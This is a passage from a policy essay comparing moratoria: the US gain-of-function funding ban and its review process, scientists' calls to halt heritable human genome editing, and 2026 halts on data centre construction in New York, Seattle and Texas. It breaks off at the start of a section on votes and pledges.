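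The policy also separates dangerous research, which it bans, from research with the "potential" to be dangerous, which agencies may fund after review. Research is dangerous if it seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so. It has the potential to be dangerous if experts would expect an outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood". Suppose a team thinks there is a one in ten chance that its experiment will produce a strain that a vaccine no longer stops. That chance is not trivial, and many people would call it substantial. The policy does not define "substantial risk", so the team cannot tell whether its proposal is banned or can be funded after review.

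The requirement for a risk mitigation plan makes this worse. Researchers whose work might be dangerous must write one that changes the experiment to ensure no dangerous research takes place. The definitions add that this is "not a plan on how to allow for" dangerous or potentially dangerous research. Read literally, that defeats the purpose of the review, which is to decide whether potentially dangerous research can go ahead. The drafters presumably meant that a plan should change the experiment, not just make the laboratory more secure.

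### Who applies the definition

All three sets of rules relied heavily on the people whose work they restricted. Under the 2024 policy, NIH expected researchers to assess first whether their own projects were covered. The 2026 policy keeps this arrangement but adds checks. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal meets either definition, their institution must certify the application, and the funding agency must look for cases they have missed. A single independent body then assesses the doubtful cases, normally within 90 days, and may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work was not covered.

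Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be checking their own work. This is partly true, but the review body only makes a recommendation, and the funding agency still decides. The agencies also set up the body, and its members will include officials. Britschgi notes that oversight fully independent of the department that funds the research would require an act of Congress. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill that the Congressional Research Service describes, would create a separate board in the executive branch to review federal funding for high-risk work.

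Privately funded research is the largest gap in all the policies. A university that receives federal life sciences funding must report its privately funded work on dangerous or potentially dangerous projects each year, but the 2026 policy does not forbid that work. The policy "strongly" encourages, but does not require, companies that take no federal money to adopt similar oversight, and warns that refusal may count against them if they ever apply for federal funding. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would need further legislation. Private laboratories are still partly regulated, because a federal programme controls who may possess, use or transfer certain listed pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds the work.

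The other gap in the funding ban is computer work. The ban allows a scientist to design a new form of a virus with software if no country or entity of concern takes part, but it applies once a proposal includes plans to make the virus. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the policy leaves the risks of combining AI with biology to a monitoring group that OSTP will convene.

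### Why widening the definition makes enemies

Suppose a government funds 1,000 projects on microbes, 20 of which could cause an epidemic if something went wrong. A moratorium with a narrow definition of gain-of-function research would stop 15 projects, ten of them dangerous and five harmless, while the other ten dangerous projects continued. A broad definition would stop 19 of the 20 dangerous projects but also a tenth of the harmless ones, so 98 of the 117 projects stopped would be harmless.

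Each of the 98 teams has a good case for an exemption, and most have a university or a professional society to help them argue it. The 19 dangerous teams can apply too. An official who hears mostly deserving appeals may start granting them by habit, and will struggle to spot the few to refuse. If the official refuses everyone, the teams will lobby to change the definition or remove it. The government can avoid some of this by writing exemptions in advance, as the 2026 policy does for the development of "essential medical products", but then people argue about what counts as essential.

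These numbers are invented, and they make the broad definition look better than it is because they assume that officials apply it evenly. If Ebright is right about the 40 suspensions, NIH used a very broad definition in 2025 and still missed most of the work that its supporters wanted to stop. A definition catches only the projects that somebody reports. Widening it does not make a reluctant programme officer more willing to report a colleague's grant, but it does increase the number of harmless projects that a cautious officer feels obliged to report. The tuberculosis researchers may have lost their funding partly because the staff overseeing bacterial research took the order more literally than those overseeing viruses did.

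The short list of 2014 avoided some of these problems. Anyone could tell whether a project involved influenza, SARS or MERS, and only 21 projects were stopped, so there were few to argue over. But the pause did not cover any other pathogen, however dangerous the experiment. Category 2 of the 2024 policy was meant to fix this by classifying experiments by what they might produce instead of which microbe they started from, while still limiting the review to pandemic threats. It also required a review, which does much less damage than a ban when officials apply it to the wrong project, though nobody knows how well Category 2 would have worked.

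### Lipsitch, Gronvall and the policy's supporters

Lipsitch cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He is less sure about the policy that followed. In an extract from *Science*'s report, which SEJ published as *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), he says the possible ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Under the policy's text, a lenient reviewer could conclude that hardly any experiment will harm society as a whole and clear nearly everything, while a strict one could conclude that almost any work on drug resistance might cause such harm.

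Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. In her view, earlier administrations tried to keep their controls from obstructing the study and treatment of disease, whereas this one treats scientists as the enemy. The policy's text does not support her claim about intention, since it expressly permits work on vaccines and other countermeasures. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, also says that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research.

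Her argument about the effects is stronger. She points out that researchers do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. Yet the 2026 policy allows penalties for failing "to recognize and report unanticipated" dangerous research. A scientist who finds that an experiment may have become dangerous must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years, and the government may treat one researcher's violation as the institution's own. A university with hundreds of laboratories might well decide that no single experiment is worth the risk. The American Society for Microbiology, now known as ASM, warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief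 strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that he would rather the government paid for safer facilities and better training.

Supporters of the policy think these drawbacks are acceptable because one accident could do so much harm. At the signing of the 2025 order, Bhattacharya denied that the research has the benefits its defenders claim: "The conduct of this research does not protect us from pandemics." He later set out three principles behind the policy: some categories of research are too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, and researchers, institutions and funders must answer for how they report those risks. The second and third would fit the 2024 policy equally well. Lipsitch and Bhattacharya both want outside scrutiny of dangerous experiments, and the policy's critics and supporters disagree mostly about the first principle and how broad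 its categories should be.

Bhattacharya and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., have both said that such research in Wuhan created the virus that causes Covid. Other scientists think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. People worried about laboratory accidents long before 2020, so the case for controlling the research does not depend on who is right, but the dispute does affect the politics. Nextgov reports that Fauci testified at a contentious Senate hearing the day after the White House released the policy, while lawmakers were still debating where the virus came from.

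### From a lifted pause to a funding ban

In 2018 an observer could have called the moratorium a failure. The government had exempted nearly half of the stopped projects, then lifted the pause after three years under the first Trump administration and left review to a panel that would see very few experiments. Eight years later, a federal ban imposed by the second Trump administration covered a much wider range of research than the 2014 pause had, with no end date.

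Even judged by what was known in 2018, the 2014 pause was not really a failure, because it ended when the condition the government had set was met. The weakness was in the framework that replaced it, whose thin record gave critics a ready argument when Covid made millions of people care about laboratory safety. The 2024 election then put some of those critics in charge of the agencies. None of this was foreseeable from the pause itself. Supporters of other abandoned moratoria cannot count on a similar change in their fortunes, because this one depended on a pandemic.

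A smaller reversal happened within the second administration. According to Britschgi, an earlier draft of the May 2025 order would reportedly have banned funding outright, and some critics were disappointed when the president signed a suspension instead. The ban they wanted came fourteen months later. In Europe, the facial recognition measure also returned after being dropped from a draft.

The ban may be less durable than it looks because it is an executive policy. A later president could replace it as easily as Trump replaced the 2024 policy, and OSTP must review it at least every four years. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes bills in Congress that would put a funding ban or an independent review into law. Either would then be harder to undo.

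### What had appeared by December 2026

Agencies must each issue guidance before anyone can apply the ban consistently, and the policy gives two different deadlines for that guidance. One section allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027, while another allows 120 days, a period that ended in the second half of November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued on the day of the release, uses the shorter deadline. The review body was due within 90 days, by late October.

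By early December 2026, NIH did not appear to have published its guidance, and there was no public sign that the review body existed. The agency released a draft biosafety policy in August, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) shows that this is a separate project to replace its decades-old guidelines on recombinant DNA.

NIH has said that it will end the suspension once both the guidance and the review body are in place, when projects flagged as potentially dangerous can go through the new process. The researchers whose grants NIH suspended in July 2025 have waited about seventeen months without learning whether their work is dangerous under the government's definition, and NIH has since added at least several more projects to the list.

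## No authority to adopt it: heritable genome editing

The US government could pause gain-of-function research because it paid for much of it. No government, agency or treaty conference has that kind of power over heritable genome editing worldwide. Scientists called for a halt in 2015, 2019 and 2025, and each time they depended on others to carry it out. These calls never became an international rule, though nobody voted them down.

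Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of a human embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting person can pass the change to descendants. Somatic editing alters other cells in a patient's body, and the patient's descendants do not inherit the change. Most scientists support somatic editing. *Trust in Science* (Guttinger, 2017) describes CRISPR–Cas9, the tool that made both kinds of editing much easier. A guide molecule leads a protein to a matching stretch of DNA, the protein cuts it, and researchers use the cell's repair process to delete or rewrite the sequence. Researchers need only a new guide for each target, whereas earlier tools required a new protein.

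### The calls of 2015

On 12 March 2015 *Nature* published a comment in which Edward Lanphier and four co-authors asked scientists not to modify human embryos, even for research. According to Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists*, they feared that a public outcry "could hinder a promising area of therapeutic development". Lanphier had a stake in that area because he ran Sangamo BioSciences, which was developing somatic treatments, and chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group. The halt would have cost his company nothing and might have protected it. His safety concerns could still be right, but his stake may explain why the request covered research, since an angry public might not distinguish an embryo experiment from an attempt to make a baby.

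The same month, a group that included the biologists David Baltimore and Paul Berg published a narrower call in *Science*. It came out of a one-day meeting of 18 people, mostly biologists, in Napa, California. As Guttinger quotes it, the group wanted to "strongly discourage" changes to the germline "for clinical application in humans" while encouraging open research on how well CRISPR worked. The group also asked for expert forums and a globally representative group to recommend policy. The call set no end date. Scientists would first have to understand the safety problems, and the phrase "if ever" left open whether clinical use should follow.

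The difference in scope soon mattered. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) describes how Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University edited unviable embryos discarded by hospitals, as basic research on an inherited blood disease. Lanphier's group wanted such work to stop, while the Baltimore text left room for it. Most Western scientists disapproved, though George Daley of Harvard pointed out that Huang had respected the usual 14-day limit on growing embryos.

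Science academies from the United States, Britain and China held an international summit that December, and its organisers, speaking only for themselves, favoured the narrower scope. The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) said that laboratory research was "clearly needed" and should proceed, but that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had dealt with safety and effectiveness and there was a broad consensus in favour. In 2017 a report from the US academies suggested that heritable editing might one day be acceptable for some serious diseases, and called for neither a moratorium nor a prohibition.

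### The edited babies and the 2019 call

In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had altered their CCR5 gene to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine without a licence. China's rule against heritable editing was only a guideline at the time, and *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* notes that guidelines are harder to enforce than laws. China's civil and criminal codes now prohibit implanting edited embryos. Foong (2025), in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, reports that He is out of prison and doing gene-editing research again, without government support.

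The Hong Kong organisers said that trials were still too risky, but that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them, meaning the steps from laboratory to clinic. Some scientists thought this was the wrong emphasis. Eric Lander, then director of the Broad Institute, a genetics centre in Massachusetts, told Scientific American that clearer lines were necessary, partly because some colleagues were focusing on regulatory approval and neglecting public agreement (*Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Editing Inherited Genes*).

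In March 2019 Lander and 17 others, including Berg and CRISPR co-discoverer Emmanuelle Charpentier, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. It would cover implanting edited embryos and creating children from edited eggs or sperm, but not laboratory research or somatic treatments (Getz and Dellaire, 2019, *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*). The signatories suggested five years, and The Transmitter reported that compliance would be voluntary.

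According to European Scientist's *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing*, the group wanted a pledge from each national government rather than a treaty. Governments would pledge not to allow any use of heritable genome editing unless certain conditions were met, including a compelling medical case and a societal consensus. A country could later choose its own policy if it did so openly and with respect for opinion elsewhere. The proposal avoided giving any country a veto over the others, as a consensus rule might have done, but it left each government to judge whether it had met the conditions.

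### Why the call did not become an international instrument

Governments do not appear to have made the pledges. The institutions best placed to ask for them supported the call but already had other plans. The heads of the US National Academy of Sciences, the National Academy of Medicine and Britain's Royal Society wrote a letter approving of the call, and so did the director of NIH. Victor Dzau, president of the National Academy of Medicine, told Scientific American that he and his colleagues had been pursuing similar aims before the call appeared. Their project was an international commission on the scientific and ethical issues. Its 2020 report made 11 recommendations on how to supervise a move into clinical use, rather than on how to persuade governments to wait.

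The World Health Organization (WHO) had set up an expert committee in December 2018. Six days after the *Nature* article, the committee asked for an international registry of studies that edit human embryos. It wanted journals to reject unregistered work and funders to make their grantees register. In 2021 it published a framework for governing all human genome editing, with ethical principles and suggestions for oversight. The WHO could recommend these measures but could not compel countries to follow them, and it could not have imposed a moratorium either.

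Jennifer Doudna, Charpentier's co-discoverer, backed a moratorium in 2015 but did not sign the 2019 call for one. She thought the time for a moratorium had passed and wanted international requirements with penalties, such as loss of funding, laboratories and the right to publish. These would have been stronger than the voluntary pledge, but no institution could impose them everywhere.

Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, doubt that a treaty would have worked. Countries can refuse to join one, can usually withdraw later, and in some legal systems must pass a domestic law before it has any effect. They cite the UN declaration on human cloning, which many countries refused to support because their scientists were already doing research it would have affected. Religious views decided other countries' positions. The science might also move on before a treaty could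 be negotiated. These points support Lander's decision not to ask for a treaty, but Kaan and colleagues also object to voluntary moratoria, because researchers can move to whichever country has the fewest restrictions.

### How much national law already forbade

George Church, a Harvard geneticist, objected in 2019 that laws in the United States, China and elsewhere already restricted editing more than the proposed moratorium would. A 2014 review of 39 countries partly supports him. It found bans in 29, 25 by legislation and four by guidelines, while nine had ambiguous rules and the United States was restrictive without a ban. A 2020 survey of 96 countries, as Zou and colleagues summarise it, found 70 with clear policies against heritable editing and none that allowed it. The other 26 had no such policy, and the survey did not cover every country.

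The American restriction is close to a moratorium. For about a decade, Congress has attached a rider of roughly 100 words to its annual spending bills. The rider prevents the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any proposal for a clinical study with edited embryos, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Such a study cannot lawfully begin without the FDA, so the rider makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. But the rider lapses unless Congress renews it. Its text also leaves open whether embryo editing is wrong or merely premature, so legislators who disagree about that can still vote for it.

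### Ten more years, and the companies

In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the industry group that Lanphier had chaired, joined the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy in calling for another halt, a ten-year global moratorium on clinical use. The Alliance's announcement, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), also calls for stronger national and international prohibitions, no academic or financial rewards for researchers who go ahead without approval, and limits on access to equipment, materials and regulatory pathways. These measures go some way towards the penalties Doudna wanted. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the statement has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures.

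| Call | What should stop | For how long | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanphier and colleagues, March 2015 | All editing of human embryos, including research | No date | Scientists, voluntarily |
| Baltimore and colleagues, March 2015 | Clinical use | No date; at least until scientists understand the risks | Scientists, with advice from a representative group |
| Summit organisers, December 2015 | Clinical use | Until it is safe and effective and has broad support | Scientists, under national oversight |
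| Lander and colleagues, March 2019 | Clinical use | Perhaps five years, then until a country meets the conditions | Governments, by voluntary pledge |
| Cell and gene therapy societies, May 2025 | Clinical use | Ten years | Governments, regulators, and those who control funding and equipment |

The ten years may not be a fixed term. Hunt, the Alliance's chief executive, co-wrote *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, August 2026), which argued against clinical use for "at least" the next ten years and for a moratorium until robust ethical, legal and global rules exist. If both conditions apply, the halt could last much longer than ten years.

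The societies had started to worry about companies. NPR (2025) reported in August that an entrepreneur, Cathy Tie, had founded the first company to announce that it would try to make gene-edited babies. She called it Manhattan Project. Under its later name, Manhattan Genomics, it advocated revising the congressional rider, and it closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Tie then started Origin Genomics, which by September was trying to prove that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks, according to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026). Another company, Preventive, says it wants to find out whether the newest tools can safely correct serious genetic conditions. Undark also mentions Bootstrap Bio, whose pitch includes raising intelligence.

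The societies answered in November 2025 with ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), which rejected the claim that the technology was ready. Base editing, a newer method that rewrites single DNA letters without cutting both strands, has since worked in human embryos, but a report that ISCT listed in June 2026 found that it fixed some mutations and created others.

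### Safety and medical need

A clinic cannot easily check an edited embryo for errors. CRISPR often changes only some cells, producing a mosaic, and a clinic can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo. If a tenth of an embryo's cells carry a harmful error and the clinic tests five at random, the chance that all five look normal is 0.9 to the power five, or about 59 per cent. Better tools would reduce errors, but Church pointed out that proving safety would still mean waiting decades for edited children to grow up. The societies' ten years might be enough to decide whether a first trial is reasonable, but the long-term safety evidence could come only from a trial.

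David Barrett, the chief executive of the American society, says there is "no compelling medical need" for heritable editing. He argues that gene therapy and somatic editing are proven ways to treat serious diseases. Most couples at risk of passing on such a disease can also have their embryos screened. If each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene and the disease requires two, each embryo has a one in four chance of being affected, so the couple can usually choose a healthy one. Screening fails when both parents have two faulty copies, because every embryo will inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, described in Undark, put such births in the United States at fewer than a dozen a year. The academies' 2020 report estimated that there might be up to 200 such couples in India for one blood disorder and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease. The need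 is rare, and it is greatest outside the countries where most of the companies and societies are.

Some enthusiasts accept that few couples need editing to avoid disease, but draw the opposite conclusion to Barrett's. Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded the company Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that germline modification was "only for enhancement", such as making babies taller or smarter. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, takes a middle position. She would start with couples whom screening cannot help and, if that proved safe, extend editing to women who produce very few embryos.

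### Does a halt without an enforcer achieve anything?

One argument for these calls is that they signal restraint and give the public time to decide. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the American rider had "held a line" while people discussed whether the halt should be temporary or permanent. But he thinks those discussions have a long way to go and that scientists are losing interest in them.

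BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* quotes critics of the 2019 call who did not think a moratorium would have deterred He, since he acted secretly and against a clear consensus. But he seems to have misjudged that consensus. According to Scientific American, he had expected a far more positive reaction, and Doudna thought he may not have foreseen the consequences. An explicit halt with stated penalties might have changed his mind, but a vague one probably would not have.

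A pledge adds little in countries that already forbid editing, except some protection against repeal. In a country without such a law, a pledge helps only if that country's government makes it. Companies have noticed that some countries lack these laws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates, and Berry suggested implanting edited embryos abroad. Tie has said that Origin Genomics will work only in the United States and obey the law, but the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing, reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that she has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way round the federal restrictions.

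### Who defines the problem

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and policy, objected in 2015 to who was calling for a moratorium. With Hurlbut and the biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha, she argued in an article reposted by the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery that a moratorium without continuing public deliberation "narrows our understanding of risks and bypasses democracy". The Baltimore group had modelled its call on the recombinant DNA moratorium and the Asilomar conference, where scientists had left ethics off the agenda. *CRISPR Democracy*, which the three published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how scientists first reduce the question to the risks they know best, such as an edit in the wrong place, and the public then has to defer to them about those risks. Anyone who raises a different question, such as whether parents should choose their descendants' genes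 at all, appears not to understand the science.

The criticism fits the 2015 texts better than the later ones. The 2019 call required societal consensus regardless of the evidence on safety, and the 2025 call followed a conference that included patients and religious leaders, but experts still chose the options. Dratwa and Prainsack asked who would decide what counts as valid knowledge and how safe is safe enough, and found no answer in the 2019 text. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha returned to the subject in *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* (2019), asking scientists to reflect on their own practices together with other scholars and representatives of the public. In May 2025 the Global Observatory for Genome Editing, a network that Jasanoff and Hurlbut had proposed, called for a charter on emerging technologies and human dignity, according to Spiked Media's *Global Observatory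 for Genome Editing 2025* (2025).

Kaan and colleagues want nearly the reverse. They think politicians understand the science only secondhand, and would rather scientists and ethicists "seize the initiative" and build norms that legislators could adopt later. They also reject "broad societal consensus" as a standard, because global inequality excludes much of the world from the discussion. The criticism of the phrase is fair, but it does not explain why the people left out should accept a consensus of specialists.

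Opinion polls do not settle whether society has reached a consensus. A 2020 Pew survey found majorities in all 20 countries it covered in favour of editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth, but majorities in 16 of those countries also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. A government could cite either result as proof of what society wants. If a halt is to last until there is a consensus, someone must declare that the consensus exists, and no institution has the authority to do that for the world.

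### Abandoned, or an informal norm?

The view behind the 2019 proposal for national pledges outlasted it. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of statements by professional and ethics bodies, found that most expressly opposed heritable editing for the time being. The organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, repeated that neither the safety evidence nor the public debate was sufficient. Some people mistakenly came to believe that governments had adopted an international moratorium, and specialists discussed what should happen when it ended. Five years after the births, a medical ethicist wrote in *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos* that the scandal had resulted in a five-year international moratorium, which other researchers thought was about to expire.

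Private institutions also enforce parts of the norm. The Broad Institute's written licences for its CRISPR technologies prohibit their use to modify the human germline, although nonprofit and government laboratories need no written licence for internal research. Journals can refuse to publish such work and funders can refuse to support it, as Kaan and colleagues recommend. These sanctions work better on academics, who need publications and funding, than on companies with private investors, which can do without journals.

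It is hard to say how much the norm has achieved by itself. The science was immature and the practice was illegal in many countries, so most researchers had other reasons to hold back. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness and did not proceed, but Zou and colleagues attribute this to the lack of official approval, not to his peers' disapproval. The calls for a moratorium probably made legislators less willing to relax the rules, though nobody has shown this.

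The norm has also become more provisional. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". In 2024 South Africa's health department issued guidelines that were more encouraging in tone than other countries'. Neither change allowed anyone to make an edited baby, but under both the question was when to allow heritable editing, as it had been in the scientists' own calls since 2015. The FDA could begin to consider applications if Congress leaves the rider out of a single spending bill, and companies are preparing the evidence they would submit.

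## Industry and electoral pressure: data centres in the United States

A US governor can hold up new data centres across a state with an order or a letter, whereas nobody had the authority to halt heritable genome editing worldwide. Two governors used this power in 2026. Kathy Hochul of New York imposed a one-year halt in July. Greg Abbott of Texas stopped environmental permits for data centres in September, then let them resume within two weeks of losing his bid for re-election on 3 November.

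A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software, including AI models. Most complaints about data centres are local. Critics say they push up electricity prices, use a lot of water, make noise and bring gas generators that pollute the air, yet provide few permanent jobs (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Halting construction has a different aim from pausing AI development. It can spare the neighbours these problems without slowing AI much, because a company that cannot build in New York can build in another state and run the same models there.

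### Seattle, New York and Maine

Seattle voted in June to stop new data centre projects for a year while it worked on its regulations (Hale, *Seattle votes for year-long ban on new AI data centers*, 2026). New York followed on 14 July with the first statewide halt. *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the halt to power costs, strained water supplies and the burden on local communities. It applies only to data centres that would use more than 50 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes (Egan, *Texas Governor Pauses New Data Centers, Mirroring Growing U.S. Skepticism*, 2026).

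Maine could have been the first state to enact a temporary halt on data centres, but the governor vetoed it and legislators lacked the votes to override the veto. Courier Texas' *Texas data center reckoning is here* puts the number of states with temporary pauses at 14 or more. That figure is probably the number of states where legislators had tried, without success, to pass one by mid-June.

| Halt | What had to stop | For how long | Who decided | Position in early December 2026 |
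|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, April | Large new data centres | Temporarily | Legislature, then governor | Governor vetoed it |
| Seattle, June | New data centre projects | One year | City | Due to end in June 2027 |
| New York, July | New data centres above 50 megawatts | One year | Governor | Due to end in July 2027 |
| Texas, August | Grid connections for data centres of any size | Until the state had audited them | Governor | Apparently still in force |
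| Texas, September | Environmental permits for data centres | Until audits of power and water were complete | Governor | Governor's office ended it after 53 days |

In all three states the governor made the final decision. An executive order needs one person's agreement, whereas a bill needs two chambers and then a signature or enough votes to override a veto. But whoever issues an order can usually withdraw it just as easily. The Texas legislature was not sitting in 2026, so it could pass a bill only if Abbott called a special session. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that opposes many data centre projects, told a House committee that only he could call one.

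Local governments often have less power to halt development than their residents suppose. Courier Texas reports that Texas cities can restrict development within their limits, but that counties, where developers plan to put nearly half of the state's new data centres, mostly cannot. Commissioners in Hood County, south-west of Fort Worth, considered a moratorium anyway, but rejected it by three votes to two after the county attorney produced a warning letter, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Texas lawmaker pours cold water on county moratorium for data center*. The article adds that a moratorium could have lasted no more than 180 days in total. Loudoun County in Virginia had also concluded that the law did not allow it to impose a blanket halt.

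More than 200 environmental groups signed a letter in 2025 calling for a national moratorium, and Senator Bernie Sanders later endorsed the idea. A second letter in 2026 had more than twice as many signatories. A national halt would stop developers from moving to another state, but it would need federal support, and President Donald Trump had criticised even the Texas pause. He called it a mistake "when a community wants it", because of the money a data centre brings.

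### How Abbott came to order a halt

Abbott had been one of the industry's strongest supporters. In 2015 he signed a law giving large data centres a 20-year sales-tax exemption, and in November 2025, at an event with Google executives, he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". He changed his position the following summer, as rural communities, many of them Republican, began to fight new projects.

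On 10 June, Governor Abbott told the state's utility regulator to make data centres pay in full for the electrical infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). On 30 June he said he wanted to end data centres' tax break and keep them out of rural neighbourhoods. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, went further in July, calling for a moratorium on all new approvals until the legislature had passed protections.

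On 3 August Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid until the regulator and the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had audited them. Developers and other large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90 per cent of it was for data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Each project had to disclose its tax breaks, its power and water use, its owners and its plans to limit noise and other nuisances. The halt covered every data centre in the queue, of any type or size, according to Foley's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). It did not affect data centres that were already running, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*.

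A developer that generates its own electricity does not need the grid, but it still needs an air permit. On 21 September Abbott also told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues air permits for facilities and stormwater permits for building sites, to issue neither to data centres until they had completed audits by ERCOT and the state's water planning board. Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* that, in Abbott's view, the agency had to wait for the audit's findings because it would have to take them into account in later decisions.

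Kearney and Crooks (2026) write in *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* that Abbott never issued a "formal moratorium". He avoided the label, perhaps because his opponent was using it, but a halt on permits until an audit is finished is a moratorium in the sense used here.

### The permits that kept coming

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality has an online filing system that approves some permits automatically, and the agency left it running for a month after Abbott's order. On 19 October, Public Citizen and the FracTracker Alliance, a nonprofit that studies industrial development, published a list of 35 permitting actions for data centres since the halt began, as Baddour reported in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (2026). The agency then suspended 17 construction approvals and had shut down the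 filing system by 21 October.

The shutdown affected many applicants who had nothing to do with data centres, because companies use the system for a wide range of air and water permits (Foxhall, 2026, *TCEQ shuts down permit filing system amid data center dispute*). They now had to submit applications physically so that staff could check whether each one was related to a data centre. This suggests that the software could not distinguish a data centre's building site from any other, in which case the order was unenforceable from the day Abbott signed it. Sam Law of FracTracker thought the pause had not been real until journalists and campaigners looked into it. Even after the shutdown, the agency seems to have kept processing some other paperwork, such as air emissions certifications for the structures that support data centres (Larned, 2026, *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data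 center-related reviews appear unchanged*).

There is no public evidence that anyone at TCEQ deliberately ignored the order. But the automatic system was running for the first 30 of the 53 days between Abbott's letter and his office's notice ending the halt.

### What happened after the election

Hinojosa beat Abbott on 3 November. Two days later ERCOT told the utility regulator that 433 of 465 projects had answered its questions about their effects on communities, enough for what it called a statistically meaningful analysis. On 13 November Abbott's office notified TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering this information. TCEQ was issuing permits again by 16 November.

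One of the first approvals was an air permit for a gas-fired power plant in the Rio Grande Valley. The plant will have 35 turbines and produce about 750 megawatts, 15 times the threshold for New York's halt. It will power a $24 billion data centre that Elon Musk's SpaceX plans at Starbase. Because the project has its own power plant, the August halt on grid connections would not necessarily stop it. Hawking (2026) reports in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* that TCEQ approved several other projects in the same period.

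The official reason for resuming does not meet the condition in Abbott's September letter, which required audits by both ERCOT and the water board. According to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), community impacts were only one of the subjects ERCOT had to examine. Gathering answers also falls short of auditing them. ERCOT planned to report its findings on 10 December and discuss them with the regulator a week later. If Abbott had waited another month, TCEQ would have had the information he had said it must consider. Neither Mesa nor The Gilmer Mirror reports whether the water board had finished its audit.

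The election explains the timing better than the audit does. Cobler described the September order as the latest in a series of efforts to slow data centres before the vote. Hinojosa's campaign had called a temporary moratorium "a scam" on its website and predicted that Abbott would probably lift it on 4 November, which was off by nine days. Still, her prediction does not prove that Abbott never meant the halt seriously. The state expected to complete the audit by the end of the year, so the halt was always going to be short, and Abbott might have lifted it in December with a finished report even if he had won.

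After his defeat, he no longer had to worry about what voters would think, and he had only until Hinojosa took office on 19 January to approve any particular projects he wanted. He has not said whether this deadline influenced him. Hawking calls the resumption "corporate-sponsored cynicism", but offers no evidence that a company asked for it.

### Votes and pledges

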